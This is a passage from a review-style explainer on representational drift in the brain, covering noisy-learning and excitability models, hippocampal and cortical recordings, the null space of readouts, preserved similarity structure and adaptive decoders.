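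The penalty limits which changes are free. In the one-neuron chain, it is smallest when both weights equal √6, or about 2.45, so the weights have nowhere to drift. With two hidden neurons, A and B, the signal can rotate from one to the other at no cost:

| Rotation | Activity of A | Activity of B | Output with current readout | Output with day-1 readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.45 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
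| 30° | 2.12 | 1.22 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 60° | 1.22 | 2.12 | 6 | 3 |
| 90° | 0 | 2.45 | 6 | 0 |

An experimenter who recorded A and B on separate days would see A drop out of the code and B join it.

In the model, a sample first knocks the weights slightly off the solution manifold. This raises the error, so later samples pull them back. While the weights are off the manifold, however, each update also moves them a little way along it. Nothing corrects this sideways movement, because the error is the same everywhere on the manifold, and it builds up as a random walk. If the inputs vary equally and independently in n dimensions, the representation of one stimulus diffuses at a rate of

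D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / 16(1 − γ)

where η is the learning rate and γ the strength of the penalty. Halving the learning rate therefore makes drift about eight times slower per sample. If γ is zero, drift stops altogether, because the network can then reproduce every sample perfectly and no sample disturbs it. What drives the drift is a small error that never goes away.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also showed that responses to a stimulus drift more slowly when the network receives it more often. By their formula for high-dimensional inputs, responses to a stimulus that makes up half of all samples drift about 46% as fast as responses to the others. The model's ratio depends on how often the stimulus appears, but the slower drift agrees with findings in the piriform cortex, where responses to familiar odors drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones.

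The noise could also come from the synapses, the connections between neurons. Shanshan Qin and colleagues (2023) added random synaptic noise to a network with a *Hebbian* rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Its representations also rotated at random. If synaptic noise causes drift, neurons whose synapses turn over faster should drift faster, a testable consequence described by the Simons Foundation (2023). The two kinds of noise should also be distinguishable. According to Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, sampling noise only reshuffles the activity patterns that the network already uses for its stimuli, whereas random synaptic noise also moves activity into previously unused directions.

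Stimuli that an animal has learned to ignore may also contribute to drift. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) studied four kinds of network, some with Hebbian learning rules and some with error-correcting ones, that learned to pass on some features of their input and suppress the rest. Representations of the relevant features drifted faster when the suppressed features varied more or were more numerous. In the simplest of these networks, a sample disturbs the weights only if it contains both kinds of feature, as when a mouse smells something irrelevant while running through a maze.

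If this happens in the brain, drift should slow in a plainer environment. In the virtual reality experiment on place cells, differences in the sensory environment had no detectable effect on how fast the cells drifted, which is some evidence against the idea. But a mouse can learn to ignore many things that an experimenter does not control, including sensations from its own body.

### Movement toward sparser activity

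Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, argue that drift along the solution manifold, unlike a random walk, has a preferred direction for a long time after learning, because solutions with the same error differ in how well they withstand noise. They illustrate this with two weights, x and y, and an error of (xy)². The error is zero wherever y = 0, so every point on the x axis is a solution.

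Suppose x = 4 and noise moves y from 0 to 0.1. The learning rule pushes y back toward zero with a strength of 2x²y, or 3.2. It also pushes x downward with a strength of 2xy², or 0.08. If noise moved y to −0.1 instead, the push on y would reverse, but the push on x would still be downward because it depends on y². The small pushes on x therefore add up, and x slowly shrinks. The valley is flatter at smaller x, so the same noise in y does less harm.

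One way for a network with thresholds to reach a flatter region, where small weight changes affect the error less, is to have fewer active neurons. A neuron far below its threshold stays silent even if its weights change a little. Ratzon and colleagues trained a network to predict what an agent moving along a corridor would see next, and kept training it long after its performance had leveled off. Many hidden neurons had become tuned to position. Over a much longer period than the initial learning had taken, the share of active neurons fell, while those still active became more informative about position. In nearly all of 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and types of noise, the network learned quickly and then drifted much more slowly in a preferred direction among low-error solutions. This drift usually reduced the share of active neurons. Noise in the target outputs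 reduced that share less but still made the neurons' activity sparser. Without noise, plain gradient descent produced no change after the initial learning.

They also ran Qin's published code and found that the same shift toward sparser activity came before the steady drift that Qin's team had described. They conclude that noisy learning has three overlapping phases: the network masters the task, then slowly moves toward sparser activity, and finally drifts with no overall direction. Most experiments would have captured only the final phase, because the animals already knew the environment well when recording began.

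Four sets of recordings from hippocampal area CA1 fit this picture. Three began when the environment was new to the animals, and the fourth began after only three to five days of experience. In all four, the number or share of active cells or place cells fell, while the average cell carried more information about place. These changes occurred over 200 minutes in one set and 8 to 11 days in the others. Mice with six to nine days of experience before recording showed neither trend. The evidence is uneven because one of the four sets allowed only a count of active cells from implanted electrodes, which can also fall when the electrodes lose cells. By Micou and O'Leary's criterion, a code that becomes more efficient is not drifting, so only the aimless phase would count as drift.

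*Stability through plasticity* reaches a similar conclusion with weights that change at random, without a bias in any direction. Any input below a neuron's threshold leaves it silent, and any input above its ceiling makes it fire at its maximum rate, but only one exact input produces a given rate in between. More weight settings therefore produce codes with many silent or saturated neurons than codes with few, so randomly changing weights will spend most of their time at those settings. The strength of this tendency depends on assumptions about thresholds and how large the weights can grow.

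### New memories and random turnover

Besides noisy practice of one task, storing new memories could also cause drift. *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* (Devalle, Zou and colleagues, 2025) builds on an old result that storing a new memory partly erases older ones if synapses have realistic limits. Suppose each new memory resets a random 1% of the synapses. About 90% of the synapses behind an old response would be untouched after ten new memories, and 37% after a hundred, so the response to an unchanged stimulus would become less and less like the original. In the paper's model, this kind of turnover in a circuit's inputs accounted for the drift statistics seen in experiments. The model implies that drift should occur wherever a circuit keeps learning or storing memories.

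In *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024) found that extra learning can slow drift. They recorded from mice that visited a familiar track repeatedly over several weeks, and put the mice in a new environment for an hour after each visit. The place cells' drift on the familiar track decreased, which surprised the researchers because they expected extra learning to speed it up. They suggest that different memories occupy different regions of the space of possible activity patterns, so each one limits how much the others can drift.

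This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the overwriting account. An hour is little compared with everything else a mouse experiences in a day, but that could explain only a small increase or no change, not a decrease. Overwriting could still contribute to drift if new memories mostly avoid the synapses that support older ones.

Synapses also change at random, even when there is no new memory to store. Without correction, these changes would eventually damage performance. In a simulation in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, a network's hidden weights changed at random while its readout weights stayed frozen and nothing corrected the errors. Its performance fell substantially, while a network that kept learning still performed well.

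Jens-Bastian Eppler and colleagues (2026) combined random change with Hebbian learning to explain drift in the auditory cortex of mice. According to the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica, they measured two kinds of correlation between neurons over several days. A *signal correlation* measures how similarly two neurons respond to different sounds. A *noise correlation* measures how their activity rises and falls together when the sound stays the same, which indirectly indicates how they are connected. Signal correlations on one day predicted noise correlations a few days later, but not the other way round. Eppler had expected the reverse, with the wiring keeping the activity stable.

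A Hebbian rule would produce this order, because it strengthens connections between neurons that respond to the same sounds. In the team's model, random change keeps altering the network while Hebbian learning stops it from losing its structure. Neither process alone reproduced the data. Noise correlations are an imperfect measure of wiring, though, because two unconnected neurons can fluctuate together if they share an input.

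An experiment on vision gives some causal support to the same idea. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports that goggles that limited mice to seeing a narrow range of orientations changed the direction in which neurons' preferred orientations drifted, but not how far. Random change could determine how far the preferences drift, while experience influences the direction.

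### Drift without changing connections

*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) groups together four explanations of drift (noisy learning, sparsification, overwriting and balanced turnover) because in all of them drift comes from synapses that stay plastic after performance has stabilized. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, Haimerl and Machens (2025) argue that slow changes in the neurons' excitability may cause much of the observed drift without any change in synapses.

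Neurons in a circuit inhibit one another, so when one becomes less excitable, it fires less and inhibits its neighbors less. The neighbors start to respond to stimuli that the quieter neuron used to cover, and their preferred stimuli shift toward its own. If the neuron falls silent, its neighbors take over. The readout weights never change, and the circuit still tracks its input with only slightly larger errors.

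Haimerl and Machens tested this in a simulated network of 2,592 neurons that responded to gratings. The neurons' firing thresholds varied slightly from day to day. Neurons dropped in and out of the code about as often as in recordings from the parietal cortex, and the correlation between days declined similarly to the way it does in the olfactory cortex.

Because the connections in Haimerl and Machens's network are fixed, a neuron's preferred stimulus can shift only a limited amount. Over many days, the changes in preferred orientation should form a hump around zero and taper off well before the maximum of 90 degrees. When noisy Hebbian learning changed the synapses in a small version of the network, this limit disappeared, and eventually any amount of change became equally likely. Haimerl and Machens point to motor cortex recordings in which the changes did form a hump.

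Evidence from other areas is mixed. In the 2013 hippocampal experiment, place cells that fell silent usually returned with the same place field, which is consistent with fixed connections. In the T-maze experiment, however, many parietal neurons developed activity peaks in new places. The excitability account also predicts that a decoder trained on data from many days will work well on all of them. Schoonover and colleagues found that training on several earlier days did not help in the piriform cortex, although Haimerl and Machens note that such a decoder may be hard to find in practice.

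It is also unclear whether these changes count as drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues classify fluctuations in excitability as noise because excitability varies around an average. If excitability in the brain behaves this way, the difference between recordings will grow for a while and then level off. Only a long experiment could distinguish this pattern from a random walk along the solution manifold.

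### Elapsed time or experience

If drift comes from learning, it should depend on how much an animal does, but if it comes from spontaneous changes in synapses or excitability, it should continue even when the animal stays in its cage. In *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, Geva, Deitch and colleagues (2023) separated these possibilities by having mice visit two familiar environments, one every two days and the other every four. They could then compare recordings separated by the same number of days but different numbers of visits, or by the same number of visits but different numbers of days.

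The passage of time changed how active the CA1 cells were, while experience changed where they fired. The changes in place tuning were specific to one environment and largely independent of the changes in activity.

The activity changes could come from slow fluctuations in excitability or from random synaptic turnover, since both continue whether or not the mouse visits the track. The changes in tuning look more like ongoing learning. They are hard to explain by excitability alone, because a cell that becomes less excitable should be affected in both environments. It is also hard to explain by random turnover alone why extra visits matter.

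A second experiment, by Khatib and colleagues (2023), looked at change within a single day. Lee and Brandon (2023), in *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*, report that the more a mouse actively explored a familiar environment, the more its spatial code drifted, regardless of how much time had passed. They caution that although both teams checked that several aspects of behavior did not explain their results, an active animal inevitably varies its behavior, so the effects of experience and varied behavior are difficult to separate completely.

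The balance between time and practice may be different outside the hippocampus. In *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* (2024), mice that had mastered a task either practiced daily for a week or spent the week away from the apparatus. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex changed their tuning by about the same small amount in both cases, which suggests that the change depended on time rather than practice. Practice could still have a small effect that didn't show up over one week.

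Activity outside the task can also change the rate of drift. In *Exercise accelerates place cell representational drift*, de Snoo, Miller and colleagues (2023) tested whether changes in the physical connections between neurons contribute to drift, and found that exercise made place cells drift faster. In Elyasaf's experiment, an hour in a new environment slowed drift, so "time" and "experience" are both too broad to predict how fast a code will change.

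### How a learning rule shapes drift

Most of these models are trained continuously on a single task. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) instead trained artificial networks on one task after another and studied how the method used to preserve old knowledge affected drift. After every new task, they showed an image-recognition network the same held-out images from the first task and compared its internal activity with earlier recordings.

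With no protection, the network soon forgot its earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, almost froze the representations, but the network learned later tasks poorly. A method that preserves the network's old outputs but lets its weights change produced moderate drift. Experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training, gave the best retention overall, and the representations drifted steadily with each new task.

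Replay also worked when a recurrent network, in which neurons feed back on each other, was trained on 18 cognitive tasks. Accuracy on old tasks was nearly always at least 95%. But after 17 further tasks, the correlation between the old and new time courses of individual neurons' activity had fallen to about 0.43. Their average activity was more stable, with a correlation of about 0.63.

Si and Qin then added a penalty to the replay method that held the first task's representation in place. The stronger the penalty, the less the representation drifted and the worse the network learned new tasks, while performance on the first task stayed the same. Fixing a representation unnecessarily can therefore impair new learning. But the penalty also made learning harder in ways that may be unrelated to drift, and a better-designed one might interfere less. The methods also differed in how well they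 retained old tasks and learned new ones, so the type of protection alone may not explain the differences in drift.

The comparison with the brain is loose. The hippocampus also replays sequences of activity during rest and sleep, but Lee and Brandon cite a study in which more replay predicted a more stable map of space. Biological replay may stabilize a code more than artificial replay does, since artificial replay only has to maintain performance.

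### Is drift useful?

All of these mechanisms could cause drift even if it had no benefit. Van der Veldt and colleagues argue that drift is a by-product of networks that balance stability against new learning. Others think the brain uses drift, and one popular suggestion is that it marks when memories were formed.

*Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* (2024) models how drift could encode time. Whenever a memory becomes active again, neurons that happen to be excitable that day join in, so the pattern of activity depends on the day. A decoder could recover the order of the days only if drift was gradual. It failed when excitability didn't fluctuate at all, and also when the fluctuations were so large that patterns from consecutive days no longer resembled each other.

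Recordings from the hippocampus show a code that could support this. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* found that, over 32 days, activity changed with time in directions at right angles to those that distinguished contexts, so a readout could identify the context whatever the date. GoodSmith and colleagues found that drift was concentrated around the transitions between episodes rather than building up evenly during each one. This pattern might be expected if drift helps to separate one visit from the next. Even if an experimenter can decode the date from neural activity, the mouse may not use that information.

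GoodSmith and colleagues found that inhibiting the dentate gyrus slows drift in CA1, which may also make a better test possible. If mice with slower drift still knew where they were but could no longer tell which of two visits came first, this would favor the dating hypothesis. If they could still tell the order, drift would look more like a side effect. The experiment would need to control for other effects of the inhibition, because researchers already think the dentate gyrus helps animals tell similar experiences apart.

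Drift may also make room for new learning. *The brain in motion* (2020) argues that it helps the brain update its memories, and Si and Qin's penalty experiment is consistent with this. *Stability through plasticity* suggests nearly the opposite. In its model, drift protects old memories by reaching codes with many silent or saturated neurons. Small changes in the input to such neurons have no effect, which makes learning harder, so the model needs a separate process to make them responsive again for new learning. Animals with slower drift should learn new tasks more slowly if drift itself makes room for learning. If drift mainly protects memories, an old code should withstand disturbance, such as the silencing of a random fraction of the cells, better than a fresh one.

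The view that drift is a by-product is simpler for now, because ordinary noise and continued learning produce most of the drift that experimenters see. The finding that an upstream circuit controls drift does not refute this view, since removing a changing input would make downstream activity steadier whether or not the change was useful. Si and Qin propose a fairer comparison between networks that drift by different amounts but retain old tasks equally well, learn new ones equally well and change their weights by the same total amount. Drift would count as useful in its own right only if the networks that drifted more had some further advantage, such as staying able to learn after a long sequence of tasks.

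## What stays the same in a population whose neurons change?

An animal could keep performing a task if the rest of its brain relies on some property of the population that drift doesn't affect. One candidate is the output of a particular readout, such as a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. Another is the similarity between the activity patterns for different stimuli, places or movements. Drift can change either one without changing the other.

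### The null space

Take a readout that adds the activity of neurons 1 and 2 and subtracts that of neuron 3:

output = z₁ + z₂ − z₃

On day 1, a stimulus produces the activity (4, 1, 2), and the output is 3. Weeks later, the same stimulus produces (1, 3, 1). All three neurons respond differently, but the output is still 3. If the third neuron's activity had been just one unit higher, giving (1, 3, 2), the output would have been 2.

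The change from (4, 1, 2) to (1, 3, 1) is (−3, 2, −1). Applying the readout's weights to this change gives −3 + 2 + 1 = 0. The *null space* is the set of all changes for which this sum is zero. With three neurons and one readout, it is a plane, so the activity can move in two independent directions without changing the output. The third direction, here (1, 1, −1), is the *coding direction*, and any movement along it changes the output.

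A null space depends on the readout. A second readout that used only neuron 1 would have dropped from 4 to 1. In general, K independent linear readouts of N neurons leave N − K free directions. Rule and colleagues warn about recording only part of a population. If two groups of neurons carry a signal in their summed activity, each group can vary widely while the sum stays the same, so an experimenter who recorded only one group would see a lot of instability that did not affect the signal.

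### How much of a random change affects a readout

A task usually involves far fewer variables than the brain has neurons to represent them, so Rule and colleagues argue that even random drift would lie mostly in the null space. Any change in the activity of N neurons can be split into components along N perpendicular directions, one of which is the coding direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these components add up to the squared size of the change. If drift favors no direction, the coding direction accounts for 1/N of that total on average, or 0.1% in a population of 1,000 neurons.

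The error still accumulates, because nothing pulls the activity back. Suppose the activity of each of N neurons takes an independent random step every day, with variance s². The squared length of the population's step averages Ns², and its squared component along the coding direction averages s². After n days, the squared error along that direction averages ns², so the typical error is s√n.

How long a readout can tolerate this depends on how far apart the patterns are. Suppose the patterns for two stimuli differ by one unit in each of 100 neurons. The distance between them is √100, or 10, so a readout with its boundary halfway can tolerate an error of 5. If every neuron drifts by about one unit a day, the typical error reaches 5 after 25 days. With 10,000 such neurons, the patterns are 100 units apart, and the typical error takes 2,500 days to reach the boundary.

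A readout therefore lasts longer in a large population, but not indefinitely. Rule and colleagues also expect the changes to build up until redundancy can no longer compensate for them, unless something corrects them. The calculation assumes that neurons drift independently and that all of them carry the signal. Real drift may fall along the coding direction more or less often than these assumptions imply, and only recordings can show which.

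### Patterns that move together

*Representational similarity* is how alike the activity patterns for different stimuli are. In this invented example, three neurons respond to three tones. By day 20, neuron 2 has taken over neuron 1's role, neuron 3 has taken over neuron 2's, and neuron 1 has taken over neuron 3's.

| Tone | Activity on day 1 | Activity on day 20 | z₁ − z₃ on day 1 | z₁ − z₃ on day 20 |
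|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | (5, 1, 0) | (0, 5, 1) | 5 | −1 |
| Middle | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 4, 3) | 4 | −3 |
| High | (0, 2, 5) | (5, 0, 2) | −5 | 3 |

The distance between two patterns is the square root of their summed squared differences. On both days, the low and middle tones are 2.2 units apart, the middle and high tones 6.5, and the low and high tones 7.1. The three patterns have rotated together. But a readout that labels a tone high when z₁ − z₃ is negative gets every tone right on day 1 and every tone wrong on day 20.

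*Statistical learning and representational drift* (Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel, 2025) compares this kind of drift to turning a chess pawn with a circle of points drawn on it. Turning the pawn changes the coordinates of every point while preserving the distances between them.

Drift in the null space can have the opposite effect, keeping the readout the same while changing how similar the patterns are. In the earlier example, suppose one stimulus moves from (4, 1, 2) to (1, 3, 1) while another stays at (1, 3, 2). The readout still gives 3 for the first and 2 for the second, but the distance between their patterns has shrunk from 3.6 to 1. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, describe the same two kinds of invariance in theories of neural networks. They also show that predicting how well a network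 performs as it learns generally requires information about its outputs and learning rule, in addition to similarity.

### Evidence from movement and navigation

The longest recordings come from monkeys. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) trained six monkeys to move a handle from a central point to one of several surrounding targets, usually eight. Implanted electrodes recorded from the primary motor cortex, the premotor cortex (which helps plan movements), or an area that senses the body's position. The team collected 137 days of data, over periods ranging from three weeks to about two years per monkey. The monkeys' hand movements stayed consistent throughout.

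For each day, the researchers reduced the electrode signals to a few shared patterns of variation, ten for the primary motor cortex, and tracked the strength of each pattern over time. They then sorted the trials by target and cut them to equal lengths, so that corresponding entries in two days' data came from the same moment of a reach to the same target. To align the two days, they used *canonical correlation analysis* to find the weighted mixture of one day's pattern strengths that best correlated with a mixture of the other day's, then the next best pair, and so on.

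In one monkey's motor cortex, aligned signals from different days were 93% as similar as signals from separate blocks of trials on a single day, compared with 38% without alignment. A decoder trained on one day's signals predicted hand velocity from another day's aligned signals almost as well as a decoder trained on that other day. The gap was larger in an example from the premotor cortex, where classifiers predicted the target before the monkey moved. A same-day classifier was right 73% of the time, compared with 54% for one used on another day's aligned signals, 23% for one used on another day's raw signals, and 12.5% for guessing.

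These results are limited evidence about drift, because Gallego and colleagues attribute much of the change between days to the electrodes picking up different neurons. Their experiment mainly shows that different samples of a population can yield the same overall pattern. According to Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, we should expect this from measures that average over many neurons, since researchers can estimate them from any sufficiently large sample.

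The alignment also allows any linear transformation, including stretching, so a good match does not show that distances between patterns stayed the same. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment could hide a linear change in the brain's own activity. But it cannot hide every change, since the match after alignment became much worse when they distorted one day's signals nonlinearly. Simulated neurons with realistic tuning to movement but no other interactions also aligned less well than the real ones.

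Hippocampal experiments come closer to testing drift because researchers can follow the same cells. In *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019) filmed CA1 neurons as mice ran back and forth along a track for water. An algorithm placed moments with similar neural activity close together on a map, without using the mouse's position. The map had separate clusters for drinking and turning at each end of the track, and for running in each direction. It kept a similar shape over eight sessions in 15 days, although the active cells on different days overlapped by only 41–64%. By matching maps from different days, the team could use the relationship between activity and position on one day to decode the mouse's position on another. Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel cite a 2020 study by Liron Sheintuch and colleagues that also found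 a stable structure in the hippocampus as individual cells changed.

The route the mice ran does not determine the map's shape by itself, though repeating it every day might have kept the shape the same. During the same task, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, had a different structure, in which the two ends of the track shared the same clusters.

### What happens when neurons die

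In recordings from the mouse auditory cortex, neurons changed their tuning while the similarities between the population's responses to different sounds stayed nearly the same. Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, played 34 sounds to mice and measured how strongly the population's responses to each pair of sounds correlated. They followed 9,451 neurons in nine control mice over 15 days. Only about 10–14% of the neurons responded to the sounds at any one time, and their tuning grew steadily less similar to what it had been at the start. The correlations between sounds hardly changed, apart from a slight decline.

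In ten other mice, the researchers used a laser to kill neurons that responded strongly to sound. They killed about 34 per mouse, or 3% of the neurons they had filmed. The next day, the surviving neurons responded less reliably and their responses to different sounds were less correlated. Within three days of the procedure, the correlations had returned to roughly their previous level. Killing a similar number of unresponsive neurons in a third group of mice had little effect, so laser damage alone did not cause the disturbance.

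Most of the recovery came from neurons that had not responded to sound before the procedure. They were more likely than usual to develop tuning like that of the strongly responsive cells. The recovery also depended on how the tuning of neighboring neurons was related. When the team shuffled neurons in the data between patches of cortex and between mice, which kept each neuron's tuning but broke up these local relationships, the recovery disappeared.

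Meanwhile, neurons gained and lost responses to sound at a higher rate than before until the end of the experiment. The population had regained its similarity structure without returning to its old rate of drift. Killing inhibitory neurons instead disturbed the structure for longer. These results suggest that the circuit can actively restore the structure. However, the main measures of recovery average over all pairs of sounds, and an average can return to normal even if the responses to some pairs have become more alike and others less.

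### Does the brain preserve similarity through learning?

Eppler and colleagues propose that perception depends on the relations between activity patterns, an idea they take from cognitive science. Many different sets of patterns can encode the same relations, so the cells that respond to a familiar song can change without changing how it sounds, as long as the population preserves how similar the song's pattern is to those of other sounds.

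Random changes in synapses could disrupt these relations. Suppose two similar tones each activate 100 of 1,000 neurons, and 60 neurons respond to both. If random turnover replaced each tone's neurons independently, the overlap would fall toward the 10 expected by chance. The population would then represent the tones as unrelated, even though each tone still activated 100 neurons.

Eppler and colleagues suggest that *statistical learning* prevents this. Statistical learning is the automatic, often unconscious process of picking up regularities from experience, as when infants learn which syllables tend to follow one another in speech. Psychologists usually study it as a way of adapting to something new, but Eppler and colleagues propose that it also continues in a familiar environment, where the stable relationships between sounds repeatedly strengthen connections that random changes have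 weakened.

The goggles experiment and the model of drift in the auditory cortex both support the view that drift combines random change with learning from experience. In *Representational drift reflects ongoing balancing of stochastic changes by Hebbian learning*, Eppler, Lai and colleagues (2026) add that the random part of their model could come from either the area's inputs or connections within it. Neither study tested whether similarity would break down without statistical learning.

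Similar sounds might keep producing similar patterns of activity without any learning. The Centre de Recerca Matemàtica reports that Eppler is investigating *random projections* as an explanation for stable perception. Suppose each neuron adds up signals from the ear using its own random weights. Two sounds that produce similar signals will produce similar sums in most neurons, and with enough neurons the chance variations largely average out. If every neuron got new random weights, its tuning would change, but the population would still represent similar sounds with similar patterns.

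Random projections could explain stable similarity more simply if the inputs are stable, but they fit the recovery experiment less well. In a purely random network, losing 3% of the neurons should barely affect the similarities among the rest, and nothing would cause other neurons to take on the lost tuning. Researchers could compare the explanations by depriving mice of patterned sound for several weeks and then testing the similarity of their responses. Similarity should decay during the deprivation if statistical learning maintains it, but last if random projections are enough.

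### Aligning the days afterwards

Even if the similarities between activity patterns persist, a downstream brain area may not be able to use them. Gallego and colleagues could align activity from two days because they knew the target and timing of every reach. A brain area that receives signals from the motor cortex doesn't have that information. In the three-tone example, reversing the rotation would make the day-1 readout work again, but that requires knowing that (0, 5, 1) now represents the low tone.

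In principle, a brain area could use the distances to work out which tone each pattern belongs to. The two patterns 2.2 units apart must belong to the low and middle tones, and the one farther from the remaining pattern must belong to the low tone. But the brain area would have to store the old distances, compare several new patterns and find the match. If all three distances had been equal, there would be no unique match.

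Alignment does not always need a label for every moment. Rubin and colleagues matched their hippocampal maps by shape, but the map of the track was symmetrical, so they had to use the mouse's actual position to decide which end was which. In areas that track the direction of a mouse's head, they found a ring, which still matches when turned to any angle. Labels are not always necessary in engineering either. *From monkeys to humans* (2023), on devices that let people with paralysis control a computer or prosthesis, cites several studies in which a fixed decoder stayed accurate on aligned signals without supervised recalibration. A computer performs the alignment in those cases, and nobody has shown that a brain area does something equivalent.

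Alignment also works between animals. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023) used canonical correlation analysis to match motor cortex signals from different monkeys making the same reaches. No brain area receives signals from two monkeys, so this match can't be evidence of a common readout. It more likely comes from similar movements and similarly organized brains, which could also explain some of the match between two days in the same monkey.

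Preserved geometry shows that the information is still there, since a newly trained decoder could use it, but not that any part of the brain reads it. In Noda and colleagues' control mice, decoders trained and tested on the same day distinguished pairs of sounds equally well throughout the experiment. Decoders trained on one day and tested on later days gradually got worse, even though the similarities between sounds had hardly changed.

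The best evidence that the similarity between neural responses matters to the animal is that it predicts how readily mice generalize from one sound to another, as Noda and colleagues note. But physically similar sounds may produce both similar neural patterns and similar behavior, even if the brain areas that control the behavior use some other feature of the activity. The mice in the laser experiment only listened passively, so we don't know whether they heard the sounds differently while the structure was disturbed. There would be much stronger evidence that the brain uses these similarities if trained mice confused the particular sounds whose patterns had moved closer together, and stopped confusing them as the structure recovered.

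## How long does a fixed readout keep working?

In the mouse parietal cortex, a fixed linear readout loses accuracy within days. Rule and colleagues found this in their 2020 reanalysis of the T-maze recordings. They fitted a fresh linear decoder to each day's data for each of three variables, then tested it on held-out data from the same day. These are the average errors across four mice:

| Variable | Average error | Error expected by chance |
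|---|---|---|
| Position along the maze | 47.2 cm | About 150 cm |
| Forward speed | 9.6 cm/s | About 20–25 cm/s |
| Direction of view | 13.8° | About 20–30° |

The position error was about a tenth of the maze's length. On any one day, around ten well-chosen neurons were enough to decode position well, and using more than 50 to 100 hardly helped. But the best neurons on one day were rarely the best on another. In every mouse, no more than 1% of cells stayed in the top tenth for usefulness on all days, and no more than 13% stayed in the top half.

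A fixed readout could not rely on the neurons with steady tuning either. Of the quarter of neurons whose preferred places moved least, at most 8% also stayed in the top quarter for signal-to-noise ratio. A good readout gives more weight to more reliable neurons, so its weights can become outdated even if every neuron keeps its preferred place.

Rule and colleagues fitted a decoder to data from one day and tested it on other days, and its error grew with the number of days in between. They used only neurons they could confidently identify on all the days, so the increase did not come from cells leaving the microscope's view.

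### One decoder for all days

A decoder fitted to one day might fail on other days only because it relies on the first day's peculiarities. Many sets of weights work about equally well on one day, and some of them might also work on the others. Rule and colleagues therefore pooled 7 to 10 sessions per mouse, spread over 7 to 15 days, and found the single set of weights that minimized the total squared error.

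This decoder recovered position, speed and direction of view fairly accurately in all four mice, but significantly less accurately than a decoder fitted separately to each day. In an invented example, only neuron A tracks the mouse's position on day 1, and only neuron C does on day 2. A decoder fitted to day 1 uses only A, so it fails on day 2. Adding A and C works on both days, but each day the sum includes random activity from the neuron that isn't tracking position. If C later stops tracking position, the sum will stop working.

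The team simulated random drift to find out whether it would have left such a compromise. They took a mouse's real neural activity and used random weights to calculate a fictitious position from it. They then changed the weights randomly from day to day, just enough that single-day decoders deteriorated as fast as they did on the real data. A decoder fitted to all the simulated days did substantially worse than one fitted to all the real days.

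The simulation came closer to the real data when Rule and colleagues confined the random changes to a small set of directions. In three of the four mice, confining them to 14 to 26 directions, about a fifth of the total, reproduced the accuracy of the all-days decoder. If drift stays within the same few directions, a readout can avoid relying on most of them. They do not exclude other explanations for the result.

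At each place in the maze, they also compared the direction of the day-to-day drift in average activity with the directions in which activity varied from run to run. The average alignment was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment. A readout that works despite ordinary variation between runs must already be largely insensitive to changes in these directions, so drift along them does little harm.

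Drift was less aligned with the directions in which activity changes as the mouse moves along the maze, scoring 0.15, but random drift would rarely have scored above 0.06 to 0.10. The observed drift therefore disturbed the code for position more than random drift would have, and the null space of a fixed readout cannot contain all of it. Rule and colleagues conclude that drift will eventually ruin any readout whose weights never change.

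The all-days decoder may also overstate how well a fixed readout could work in practice, because the team fitted it using data from the last day as well as the first. A brain area that set its weights on day 1 would have no information about which combination of neurons would still work on day 10. Even with this advantage, the decoder became less accurate as the team included more days.

### How much the weights would have to change

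Rule and colleagues next asked how much a readout would have to change to stay as accurate as a fresh decoder. They gave every day its own weights but penalized differences between consecutive days, minimizing

(1 − λ) × (sum of squared decoding errors) + λ × (sum of squared changes in the weights)

With λ at 0, each day gets its own best decoder. As λ approaches 1, changes are penalized so heavily that all the days share one decoder. Between these extremes, changes of about 12–25% per session were enough to match the decoders fitted to each day separately. This estimate does not depend on any particular learning rule, but it assumes that something in the brain can find the right changes.

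The team then tested a simple rule that might find them, called *least mean squares*. At every moment, the readout makes an estimate, compares it with the true value and adjusts each weight:

error = true value − estimate

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η × error × zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activity of neuron i, wᵢ is its weight and η is a small learning rate. Suppose two neurons have activities of 2 and 1 and both weights are 0.5, so the estimate is 1.5. If the true value is 2, the error is 0.5. With η at 0.1, the weights rise to 0.6 and 0.55, and the same activity now gives an estimate of 1.75. The more active neuron's weight changes more because it contributed more to the estimate. If a neuron falls silent, its weight stops changing, while the weights of the neurons that take over its role increase until the error disappears.

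The rule is biologically plausible because a synapse would need only its own input, its current strength and a shared error signal. Using data from 144 neurons in one mouse, the team set the initial weights from the first two sessions and then let the rule run. With weight changes of about 10% a day, its average position error was 47 cm, within 3% of the all-days decoder's. Without further learning, the initial decoder got steadily worse. The rule's error tended to rise briefly at the start of each session, as expected if the code had changed since the last one.

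Higher learning rates made the rule more accurate than the all-days decoder. Some of that gain may have little to do with drift, because a readout that constantly receives the true position can do well by following the last few seconds of feedback.

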